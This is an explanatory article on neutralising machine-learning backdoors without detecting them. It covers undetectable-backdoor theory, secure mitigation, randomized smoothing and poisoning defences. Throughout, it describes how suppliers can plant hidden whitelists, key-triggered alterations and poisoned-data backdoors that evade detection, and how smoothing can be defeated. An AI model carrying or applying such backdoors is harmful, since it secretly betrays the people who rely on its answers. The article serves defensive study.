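# Removing backdoors from models without first detecting them

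## What does it mean to remove a backdoor without detecting it?

In machine learning, a backdoor is behaviour built or learned into a model that causes errors on particular inputs while leaving average accuracy high. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that activates the backdoor. The problem arises mostly because many organisations don't train their own models. Training takes computing power, data and expertise, so they pay a specialist company to do it or download a finished model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one. The people who trained the model may then know things about it that its users don't.

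Most defences begin by looking for the backdoor. A smaller, more recent group skips the search and applies the same treatment to every model, or every answer, whether or not a backdoor is there.

### What an accuracy test leaves open

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, treat a model simply as a function f that assigns a label to every input. How the function works inside makes no difference to their argument. The inputs come from a population distribution D, the source of inputs and correct labels on which the user wants the model to do well: all the tax filings of a country, say, each paired with the fact of whether it is fraudulent. (The inputs alone form the input distribution.) The correct labels are the ground truth. The world sets them, and the supplier of the model has no say in the matter. The population loss is the model's average error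 on D, which for a yes-or-no question is just the probability of a wrong answer:

L(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], where (x, y) is a random draw from D.

A user can easily estimate this loss by running the model on random cases with known labels and counting the errors. Estimating it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, or roughly ten thousand for a precision of one percentage point, regardless of the model's size.

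Many functions share the same low loss, so the user cannot tell from the test which one they have received. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a procedure that adversarially picks one function from all those whose loss stays below some threshold. They deliberately keep the definition broad, without mentioning neurons or even triggers, so that it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

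In their example, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, wants a model to screen filings. Human auditors will check the filings the model flags as likely fraud, and no one will check the rest. The IRS cannot build the model itself, so it buys one from a company called Eve. The model is right on 90% of filings chosen at random from the US population, and the IRS accepts it.

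Eve may have included a secret whitelist of people whose filings always pass and a secret blacklist of people whose filings are very probably sent to an auditor. In a hypothetical population of 100 million filings, with 1,000 names on the lists, the lists can change the population loss by at most 0.001 of a percentage point. A tester who draws 100,000 random filings should expect to find about one listed person, whose wrong result would not stand out among about 10,000 ordinary errors.

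Eve may instead be selling tax evasion. Every possible filing then has some minor alteration that makes the model approve it, such as writing "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street". Only Eve has the key needed to find the right alteration, and evaders pay her to apply it. Filings altered in the right way almost never turn up by chance, so the accuracy test misses them.

*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the gap as one between average-case and worst-case performance. Accuracy measures only the average case, and an attacker picks cases where failures barely change the average.

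### Four different tasks

A defender in the position of the IRS could be after several things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Model-level detection means deciding whether Eve's model has a backdoor. If it does, the IRS can send the model back. Input-level detection means deciding whether a particular filing activates a backdoor, so that an auditor can take over that case. Neutralising a backdoor means stopping it from affecting the answers the IRS acts on, whether or not it remains in the model. For example, the IRS might keep running Eve's model but never use its raw answer to a filing, only one computed from its replies to other questions. Removing a backdoor means changing or replacing the model so that it no longer contains the backdoor.

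A reliable input-level detector would neutralise a backdoor without removing it. Detecting that a model has a backdoor does not neutralise it by itself, and an office with no other supplier is then left with a model it dare not use. Neutralising or removing a backdoor does not logically require either kind of detection, and what follows covers how to do both without it. The same question applies to a model with a hidden goal, meaning a goal that does not show during training and testing. A mitigator is an algorithm that takes a suspect model and returns something safe. A local mitigator returns a safe answer to one question at a time, and a global mitigator returns a whole safe model.

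Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, divides the field further by separating out the task of reconstructing the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The paper opens by claiming that defence requires this reconstruction, because an attacker who can produce unlimited new triggers will stay ahead of anyone who blocks them one by one. That seems right about filters, but it does not hold for a defence that never checks whether an input is a trigger. Kaneko also lists removing the behaviour without identifying the rule as a separate problem, but the paper's results do not address it.

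### Why detection can fail

Practical detectors look for marks that known attacks leave behind. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, finds the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to each label, and flags the model if one label needs an abnormally small change. This catches triggers confined to a small patch of an image but can miss triggers spread thinly over the whole image. Attackers then design attacks to evade the detector, and defenders design new detectors for those attacks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) describes the field's history as a cat-and-mouse cycle of this kind.

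Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no feasible algorithm can detect certain backdoors, unless standard assumptions of cryptography are false. They compare an honest training procedure with a malicious one that also gives the attacker a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly alter any input to change the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm (the theorist's usual stand-in for "feasible") can tell the two procedures' models apart noticeably better than by guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on whether the detector has black-box access, which only lets it query the model and see the answers, or white-box access, which also includes the code and parameters.

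The black-box result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a malicious counterpart whose backdoor no efficient algorithm can detect through queries. The assumption is mild, since all cryptographic protocols depend on such functions, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. Someone who inspects the model's internals may well notice something odd, but no efficient method will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Nobody without the key can use examples of triggered inputs to make new ones.

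The white-box result gives a stronger kind of guarantee but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer of random weights that are never adjusted. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even given all the weights and training data. These problems concern finding short vectors in regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That result assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of noticing that random data vary a little more along one hidden direction that involves few coordinates. Its guarantee is also a little weaker because, as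 Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) remark in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the cryptographer's strict sense.

The IRS can't reliably protect itself from Eve's side business by testing whether small changes of wording flip the model's answer. An attacker can produce a classifier in which every input has a nearby version that flips the answer, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a classifier in which no input has one. Certifying robustness therefore faces the same obstacle as finding the backdoor.

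These results show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that they are common. It is also unclear how much advantage the white-box backdoors give their owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice-based construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the ones the key provides. One-hidden-layer networks with random weights are also very different from the deep networks used in practice.

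Work from 2026 narrows that last gap. Bogdanov and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for deep feedforward networks, even against detectors with unlimited computing power, provided that the first layer is a fixed random compression of the input, the later layers neither stretch nor squeeze distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. A detector keeps a small advantage, roughly the square root of the ratio of the first layer's output size to its input size. Their backdoor is unusual in that it makes very different inputs give almost the same output. Choudhary and colleagues give a proof for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Eggen and colleagues object that this proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which the attacker has added random noise, rather than with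 the original itself. Their own backdoor, for a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, does not rely on such a noisy copy, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. The theoretical case is therefore suggestive but not yet settled for the image models that people deploy.

Many backdoors, however, get into a model through poisoned training data, where the attacker's rule acts only through the labels on the examples. Kaneko points out that a training procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples is also an algorithm for learning that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, as a rule that depended on one secret position in the input became easier to install, it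 also became easier to reconstruct. With a cryptographically hard rule, both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

This helps someone investigating a known attack. It is less useful to the IRS, which would need full access to the weights and a set of filings already labeled as triggering the backdoor or not. If the IRS has never knowingly seen one of Eve's altered filings, it has no such set, and the theorem does not establish whether the model has a backdoor.

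A customer could in principle prevent the backdoor instead, by having Eve supply a cryptographic proof that she ran an agreed training procedure honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this in 2022 and found it awkward. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof must also cover the random numbers, because tampering with those is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. A more serious limit is that the proof suits a customer who knows exactly what training to order and lacks only the computers, since a customer who is buying expertise has no agreed procedure to check against. Alam and Saalmann add that no such proof protects against a supplier who trains honestly on false data.

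### The handwashing analogy

The conclusion drawn in 2022 was that users of a model from an untrusted source have to assume that it may have a backdoor, and that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. One of the four researchers behind the theorem, Or Zamir, compared this to protecting against germs. In the Institute for Advanced Study's article *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), his example was antibacterial gel against the coronavirus. He told Quanta Magazine that it was like hand sanitizer, and the 2024 paper compares it to handwashing. People can't see pathogens on their hands, but they wash anyway because washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

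It is unclear how anyone could remove a backdoor they cannot find, or how they would know afterwards that it was gone. The second problem is worse. Suppose some treatment turns Eve's model into a new one. The natural check is to examine the new model for backdoors, but the 2022 theorem gives reason to think that a clean result might be no evidence that the backdoor is gone.

The IRS can remove any backdoor Eve planted, without looking for it, by throwing her model away and training another from scratch on data it trusts. Nobody has to test the new model for her backdoor, since nothing in it came from her. The idea of removing a backdoor without detecting it is therefore not contradictory. But the IRS went to Eve to avoid training a model, so Goldwasser and colleagues require a mitigator to be much more efficient than learning from scratch. They also require its answers to stay accurate, which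 rules out the equally safe option of giving every filing the same verdict.

Training from scratch also shows that when inspection cannot provide confidence in a model, knowing how its new answers arose could. Similarly, people trust soap without examining their own hands under a microscope because somebody has studied what it does to pathogens in general. The corresponding requirement for a suspect model is that treatment should produce essentially the same result whether or not the model had a backdoor, so that Eve's choices do not affect the result.

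The analogy fails at one point. Soap works because pathogens differ physically from skin, but no efficient test can distinguish an undetectable backdoor from the rest of the model. The defence in the 2024 paper instead relies on the ground truth. It assumes that the correct labels follow some known kind of pattern, which Eve cannot alter, so the defence depends on the task. The paper opens with tax fraud, but its theorems cover labels that lie close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees, and it offers no argument that fraud is like any of these.

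## What would prove that a backdoor has been neutralised?

Inspecting a model and finding no backdoor proves little, so the proof has to be about the algorithm used to remove backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues define what such an algorithm must do to any suspect model. They released the definition in 2024 and published it in June 2025 at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Once someone has proved that an algorithm meets the definition, nobody needs to search the models it produces for backdoors.

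### A reference model that Eve cannot influence

If a backdoor is an adversarial choice among accurate functions, the remedy is to replace Eve's choice with a standard one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this canonicalization. Each population distribution D gets a canonical model, a clean reference model that is accurate on D and is defined without using the model Eve supplied. The canonical model is actually a probability distribution over models, written G_D, because a training procedure that uses random samples and random numbers rarely returns the same model twice.

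Let M be a mitigator that can query the suspect model f and draw correctly labelled random samples from D, and let g be the model it returns. M is secure, with thresholds ε₀ and ε₁, if two conditions hold for every f with L(f) ≤ ε₀:

- Security: the distance between the distribution of g and G_D is at most μ(s).
- Accuracy: the probability that L(g) reaches ε₁ is at most μ(s).

The defender sets the security parameter s, and a larger s means more work and a smaller chance of failure. The function μ must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/s, 1/s² or any other inverse power of s. One of the paper's algorithms fails on a given question with probability at most 4e^(−s), so at s = 20 the risk is below one in a hundred million.

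In the 2026 lecture that Alam and Saalmann wrote up, Neekon Vafa, one of the paper's authors, restated the definition using a simulator, an imaginary algorithm that can draw samples from D but never sees the suspect model. The mitigator is secure if its answer to every question is distributed almost exactly like the simulator's. The reasoning, common in cryptography, is that if someone who never saw Eve's model could have produced the same answers, the answers contain nothing that came from Eve.

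### Why the order of the choices matters

The full definition requires a single failure bound μ that applies to every input size and every population distribution in some family. Each combination of input size and population distribution must have one canonical distribution. For every value of s and every suspect model with a low enough loss, the mitigator's output must be accurate and close to that canonical distribution.

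The canonical model comes after the population because a model that is accurate on American tax filings has to depend on American tax filings. It comes before the suspect model because otherwise each suspect model could have its own canonical model, which would make the definition worthless. A "mitigator" that returned Eve's model unchanged, with her whitelist intact, would then pass, because Eve's model could serve as its own reference, with zero distance and acceptable accuracy.

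With the order as it stands, suppose Eve might send any of three models: one that whitelists Ann, one that whitelists Ben, and an honest one. If the mitigator's output lies within μ(s) of the same G_D in all three cases, any two of the outputs lie within 2μ(s) of each other (for a distance that obeys the triangle inequality). The IRS therefore gets practically the same output whichever model Eve sent.

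"Every suspect model" also includes any model Eve makes, even if she has unlimited computing power and knows the mitigator's code and the canonical model in full. She lacks only the random numbers that the mitigator draws after she delivers her model. Because μ is fixed before she chooses her model, she can't find an unusual one on which the chance of failure shrinks more slowly.

### Whole models and single answers

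A global mitigator removes the backdoor by using its samples and random numbers once to produce a model that the IRS can run in place of Eve's. A local mitigator draws fresh random numbers for each filing, x*, and only neutralises the backdoor, because Eve's model stays in service behind it.

The local guarantee holds for each x* separately, including an x* that Eve has chosen or altered with her key. A guarantee that held only on average over filings would not help, because the accuracy test already provides one. Local mitigation can take far less work than rebuilding a model, but it must be repeated for every answer, which matters to an office with 100 million filings to process.

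### How close is close enough?

For the distance between the mitigator's output and the canonical model, the strictest measure in the paper is total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = sup over all A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Two examples of events are "the model approves Ann's filing" and "the model approves every filing that Eve has altered with her key". If the total variation distance is at most μ(s), the probability of either event under the mitigated model exceeds its probability under the canonical model by at most μ(s). The same bound holds for every event, so nobody has to list the events that matter or be able to test for them.

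Total variation distance accounts for every event, including the one defined by Eve's key. A more familiar measure, which counts two models as close when no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, is too weak here. Choudhary and colleagues compare their backdoored classifier with a clean reference copy. They prove, under a condition on how decisively the original classifies, that this copy gives the same label as the original on every input, triggered or not. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient detector can distinguish the backdoored model from such copies, so the weaker measure would count the backdoored model as neutralised before anyone had treated it.

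For models that predict numbers, total variation distance is often too strict. If one model answers 3.42 and the other 3.4200001, their distance on that question is 1, the maximum, although no user would care. The local mitigators in the paper therefore meet a condition called cutoff loss security. There is a canonical function g_D, and for every input x* the mitigator's answer y* satisfies

Pr[|y* − g_D(x*)| ≥ δ] ≤ μ(s).

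The answer is within δ of the canonical one on every input, except with negligible probability. The suspect model must meet a tighter tolerance, δ₀, but only on most inputs drawn from D.

This still leaves Eve some influence over the answers. Suppose the IRS asks for underpaid tax in thousands of dollars and audits everyone above 5. With δ = 0.1, Eve may be able to move an answer by up to $100 in either direction, and so decide whether a filing with a canonical answer of 4.95 is audited. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has full control inside the error bar of their basic mitigator for linear functions. They add an optional requirement that y* equal the canonical answer on average, which prevents the attacker from biasing the answers but still lets the attacker affect how much they vary.

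### Trading precision for less influence

A user who finds that unacceptable can turn cutoff security into a form of total variation security by rounding. The user chooses a number β > 0 and sets the grid width to α = δβ. The new mitigator runs the old one to get y, draws a random offset b between 0 and α, and rounds y + b down to a multiple of α. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, on every input, the result is within μ(s) + 1/β in total variation of a new canonical answer, which is the old one rounded in the same random way. The error tolerance grows from δ to δ(1 + β).

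If δ = 0.1 and β = 10, the grid has width 1, so the answers are whole numbers. Suppose the canonical answer before rounding is 3.42. Adding a random offset between 0 and 1 and rounding down gives 3 with probability 0.58 and 4 with probability 0.42. If Eve pushes the answer up as far as she can, to 3.52, the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52. She has moved a probability of 0.1 from 3 to 4, which matches the bound 1/β. With rounding, the error can reach 0.1 + 1 = 1.1.

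The offset b must be random. With a fixed grid, Eve could pick a case where the canonical answer is 3.98, push it to 4.02 and change the rounded answer from 3 to 4 every time. She has to commit to her model before the mitigator draws b, so she can't know where the boundary will fall.

Cutting Eve's influence to 0.01 requires β = 100. With the same δ, that means a grid of width 10 and errors of up to 10.1. Raising s does not help, because it does not affect the 1/β term. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result weak for this reason. Rounding also leaves Eve's shift in the average, so the mean answer in the example is still 3.52, not 3.42. It replaces her small, certain shift with a large one that happens one time in ten. Over ten separate answers, each with its own offset, the bound on her total influence rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The rounded version therefore suits someone who needs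 a few coarse answers better than an office that processes filings in bulk.

### Why the guarantee justifies trust

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a user can trust answers that began with Eve's model if they accept only that the canonical distribution is one they would gladly take a model from and that the distance measure captures what they care about. The canonical distribution could be, for example, a random choice among all models with a low enough loss, or the output of an honest training procedure, which is what the IRS would have obtained by doing the work itself.

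Goldwasser and colleagues compare this with differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from personal data. Under that standard, people can safely contribute their records because the published result will be essentially the same whether they do or not. Similarly, the IRS can safely use Eve's model because a backdoor would make essentially no difference to the result. Differential privacy measures closeness by the largest value of ln(P(A)/Q(A)) over all events A. Goldwasser and colleagues rank its protection below their total variation guarantee and above cutoff security, presumably because differential privacy usually allows a modest constant as the bound, while theirs is negligible. For bounds of equal size, the logarithmic measure is stricter than total variation.

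Secure mitigation also resembles differential privacy in its formal definition. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) studies learning algorithms whose output stays close to a reference distribution that does not depend on the particular sample. Some use a single reference for all populations, while others use a reference that may differ between populations. A class of functions can be learned accurately with a single reference exactly when it can be learned accurately under pure differential privacy, the strictest version. Letting the reference vary corresponds instead to approximate differential privacy, which permits a small chance of failure. Secure mitigation also lets the reference vary with the population, but it limits the influence of a whole suspect model rather than that of one person's record.

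The formal definition requires only that a suitable canonical model exists, not that it is benign. If the programmer who wrote the mitigator added a whitelist of their own, the output could still match a fixed, accurate canonical model that was chosen without regard to Eve but contains the programmer's whitelist. Users therefore have to check which canonical model the proof uses. In the paper's basic result for linear functions, it is a linear function close to the true labels, which seems hard to object to. Instead of trusting Eve's model, users trust a short published algorithm and its proof, which are much easier to check.

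### Two preconditions

The guarantee applies only if the suspect model has a loss of at most ε₀ and the population distribution belongs to a suitable family.

The IRS can check the loss for itself, using on the order of 1/ε₀² clean labelled samples, and reject the model if it fails. The threshold ε₀ can be strict. In the paper's theorem for yes-or-no labels, it can be at most (1/12)², about 0.7%, even in the most favourable case. Checking that takes roughly 20,000 labelled filings, and Eve's model, with its 10% error, would fail. The definition allows higher thresholds, but someone would need to find an algorithm that works with them.

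The check also requires clean samples, so Eve must not supply them. It requires f to be a fixed function too, so the IRS needs its own copy of the model. If Eve runs the model on her own servers, she could answer honestly during the test and differently afterwards.

It is harder to establish whether the population belongs to a suitable family. The paper's theorems assume that the labels follow a known pattern and that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set. Goldwasser and colleagues say that they know of no general description of suitable populations. An efficient test may exist for some families, and they cite a 2018 result by Weihao Kong and Gregory Valiant that provides one for nearly linear labels, under certain assumptions. They also suggest that for some global mitigators it might be possible to prove that an accurate output implies a suitable population. In general, however,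 the defender has to assume that the ground truth has the right structure. This is the only security assumption, because they assume nothing about Eve's model that the defender cannot verify.

Eve cannot alter the ground truth, but the IRS can be mistaken about it. If it wrongly believes that fraud follows a simple pattern, the proof no longer guarantees protection, and there may be no visible sign of this. An accurate output would not show that the protection held, because accuracy is an average and Eve may still control particular filings.

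### Why it must cost less than retraining

Discarding Eve's model and training a new one trivially satisfies the security and accuracy conditions, because the distance to the canonical distribution is exactly zero if that distribution is the output of the same training procedure. The paper's formal definition does not exclude this, and its demand for efficiency is not part of that definition. Alam and Saalmann's notes include efficiency as a third condition alongside security and accuracy.

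Mitigation can take fewer resources than training from scratch only if it makes use of Eve's model. Someone who trains from scratch receives random labelled examples, while a mitigator can also query the suspect model on inputs it chooses. For nearly linear labels, training from scratch takes a number of labelled samples at least proportional to the number of input features, but the paper's basic local mitigator uses only those needed for the accuracy check. If the simulator in Vafa's version took few resources to run, the IRS could run it and would not need Eve. A worthwhile mitigator must therefore get substantial help from her model while passing on almost none of her choices.

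### The ordinary errors remain

A secure mitigator can still give wrong answers, because its output has to match the canonical model's, and the canonical model makes mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues do not require the defender to recover the correct label of a particular input, whereas a definition from the same year by Paul Christiano and three colleagues does.

Accuracy may even fall, because the theorem for yes-or-no labels requires ε₁ to be more than four times ε₀. In the most favourable case, if the suspect model is wrong on 0.7% of filings, the mitigated model's error is guaranteed only to stay below about 3%, which could mean 3 million wrong verdicts on 100 million filings. If the canonical model wrongly flags a taxpayer, the mitigated model will probably do the same, whichever company supplied the suspect model.

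The same goes for tricks with wording. If the canonical model happens to approve a fraudulent filing when the address is written "133 E 64th St.", the mitigated model will very probably approve it too, and an evader who discovers this can exploit it. Eve can look for such weaknesses like anyone else, but the secret key she built into her own model no longer gives her an advantage.

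## Does averaging a model's answers over nearby inputs remove a backdoor?

Randomized smoothing is a simple way to use Eve's model without relying on any single answer. The user queries the model on many slightly altered copies of a filing and takes the most common label. Researchers developed the method to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make an honestly trained model err. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest guarantee for it. Smoothing needs only black-box access and treats every model and every input alike, so it looks like a natural way to neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

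### The procedure and its certificate

An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The defender chooses a noise level σ and then, for each input:

1. draws d random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds them to x;
2. queries the model on this noisy copy and records the label;
3. repeats this n times and returns the most frequent label, or none if the vote is too close.

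Let p be the probability that the model gives the winning label to a noisy copy. For a yes-or-no question, the smoothed model gives that same label to every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a vote of p = 0.9 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives about 1.16. An even split gives zero.

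The proof uses the fact that shifting the input by a distance δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, so the old and new clouds largely overlap if δ is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the model's labels switch at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and the probability of the winning label drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ). This is above one half exactly when δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof holds regardless of how the model works or who made it, and nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

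The defender has to estimate p by querying the model. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 queries per input to certify a radius, which took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. A prediction without a certificate took 100 queries and 0.15 seconds.

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but the noise also hides detail the model uses to classify the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. It labelled 49% of the photographs correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5 at σ = 0.25, and 12% with a radius of at least 3 at σ = 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1, as is changing 100 pixels by a tenth of the full range.

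Even these figures required a model trained on noisy images. A heavily noised photograph is so unlike an ordinary one that a model trained only on clean photographs may be unable to classify it. The IRS would therefore have to ask Eve to train with noise. It would also have to measure the smoothed model's accuracy, because the accuracy of Eve's model on ordinary filings is a poor guide to its accuracy on noisy ones.

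### What smoothing stops

Suppose Eve's model wrongly approves one exact filing and labels everything around it correctly. Noisy copies almost never land on that filing, so the majority vote gives the correct label. Smoothing also defeats a trigger that moves a fraudulent filing a short distance to an isolated wrong point. If the model flags noisy copies of the original filing with probability 0.9 when the noise has σ = 0.5, no alteration shorter than 0.64 can make the smoothed model approve it.

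The certified radius has to exceed the size of Eve's alteration, and she can influence both. Alam and Saalmann point out that if a backdoor makes the labels switch sharply near an input, p falls towards one half and the certified radius shrinks towards zero.

### Corrupting the whole neighbourhood

The certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same label, but that label may be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes smoothing ineffective against a malicious supplier. The supplier can pick a target input and make the model wrong on every input near it.

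Eve can do this while barely raising her model's population loss. Suppose a filing consists of 20 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, filings are spread uniformly, and the IRS uses σ = 0.1. About 98% of the noisy copies of Ann's filing then lie within a distance of 0.6 from it. A ball of that radius contains less than one millionth of all possible filings. If Eve's model approves everything in the ball, its population loss rises by less than 0.0001 of a percentage point, and the smoothed model approves Ann with p of at least 0.98. The IRS can even certify that every filing within about 0.2 of Ann's gets the same approval. Real filings are not spread uniformly, and a ball in a crowded region would raise the loss more, but Eve can choose targets in sparser regions.

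Smoothing therefore fails the definition of secure mitigation, because the smoothed model still depends on which neighbourhood Eve chose to corrupt. The defence in the 2024 paper avoids this by querying random points that may lie far from the input. Eve cannot corrupt the answers at many of these points without failing the accuracy test.

### Averaging numbers instead of counting labels

In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed a related defence for models that return a number between −1 and 1. The defender replaces the model h by its average over noisy copies,

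h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)], where t is Gaussian noise of width σ.

For any two inputs x and x′, the averaged outputs satisfy

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

This holds for every h, even one designed maliciously, because the bounded outputs limit how far any group of noisy copies can shift the average. With about 1,060 queries, the defender can estimate h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99% probability, regardless of the number of features.

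Keeping the answers accurate requires assumptions about the task. If the ground truth changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are uniform over some region of finite volume, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error. With d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, a model with an average error of 0.05 could end up with 0.15. Averaging with this σ also limits how far an alteration of length 0.03 can move the output, to at most 0.23. Once the alteration is longer than about half of σ, this limit exceeds 2 and rules nothing out, since outputs between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2.

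A defender who is unsure about the assumptions can still apply the averaging and measure the accuracy afterwards, because the limit on sudden changes holds without them. But the accuracy guarantee is only an average, so Eve can still corrupt a whole region around a target. An attacker who knows σ can also use larger alterations. Goldwasser and colleagues, who recommend the method only with caution, warn of this and note that error-correcting codes could make one of their own backdoors survive noise much smaller than its trigger.

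### Rewording text

A defender cannot add Gaussian noise directly to words, so the nearest equivalent for a language model is to reword the input. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a defence that uses Google Translate to translate a text into German and back into English, assuming that this removes the trigger but keeps the meaning. The defence is a detector that compares the model's responses to the original and reworded texts, but a defender could skip the comparison and always use the answer to the reworded text. If the IRS wrote every address in one standard form, that would defeat the "133 E 64th St." trick but not a whitelist of names.

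The assumption is doubtful for triggers that aren't particular words. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), attackers have used sentence structure, writing style, and the way a specific model paraphrases text as triggers. If the trigger is a model's way of paraphrasing, rewording the input could activate the backdoor instead of disabling it. Filters that look for unnaturally phrased inputs have a similar weakness, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) judges them insufficient against triggers made of whole sentences or grammatical patterns.

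The survey also describes a defence that puts a few correctly answered examples before the unchanged input, to steer a poisoned model back to proper behaviour. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested a run-time defence of this type on Meta's language model Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had to judge whether film reviews were positive. Clean accuracy was 94.32%, but the attack still succeeded 17.85% of the time. The paper proposes a competing method that changes the model itself, and this cut the attack's success rate to 1.25%. In a different test, attacks using sentence-structure triggers still succeeded against that method 23.07% of the time. All these results apply to particular attacks, and none of the text defences provides anything like the radius R.

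### Voting among models trained on separate data

In smoothing, Eve controls every vote because they all come from her model. The situation is different if the defender trains the models and the attacker can tamper with only some of the training data.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into k disjoint shares, train one model on each share and return the label with the most votes. An example's content alone determines its share, so inserting one example does not move the others. Each insertion or deletion therefore affects only one model and at worst shifts one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two.

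With 100 models and a vote of 60 to 40, the answer therefore withstands 10 insertions or deletions, or 9 if ties go to the other label. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the same vote withstands only about 5 alterations. Within that limit, the answer is the one clean data would have produced, whatever the poisoned examples contain.

More shares give more votes but leave each model with less training data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The certificate in the table is the number of insertions and deletions that at least half of the test images provably withstand.

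| Data | Models | Certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |

The 509 examples for digits are about 0.8% of the training set, and the nine for CIFAR-10 are less than 0.02%. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models makes both accuracy and protection worse. Better algorithms may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and each model learns from as few examples as possible, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best achievable protection.

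The vote also protects against inputs that carry a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this requires the trigger to have no effect on models trained without poisoned data. This assumption seems reasonable for a small mark in the corner of an image, but not for an alteration that would also cause errors in a model trained on clean data.

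Defenders can also apply smoothing to the training data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats training and prediction as one function and adds noise to its input, which is the whole dataset plus the question. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) developed the same idea by training 1,000 models, or 200 for larger images, on separately noised copies of the data and letting them vote. The result is certified only if the trigger patterns are faint. The permitted size of each pattern is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of poisoned examples, so with 100 of them it is a tenth of the size permitted with one. The certificate does not cover attacks that only change labels.

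Weber and colleagues tested patterns of size 0.1 on images for which the attack had succeeded against an undefended model. They could certify a correct answer for 23% to 25% of these images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for 9% to 16% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy measured without requiring a certificate was higher, at 40% to 43% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about four percentage points.

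Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine the two approaches by training each model on a small random sample of the data and adding noise to the sample. Few poisoned examples reach any one model, so less noise can mask their effect. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s with 2% of the training images poisoned, they certified correct answers for over 45% of test images, while RAB could certify nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. Their ensembles contain 1,000 to 10,000 models.

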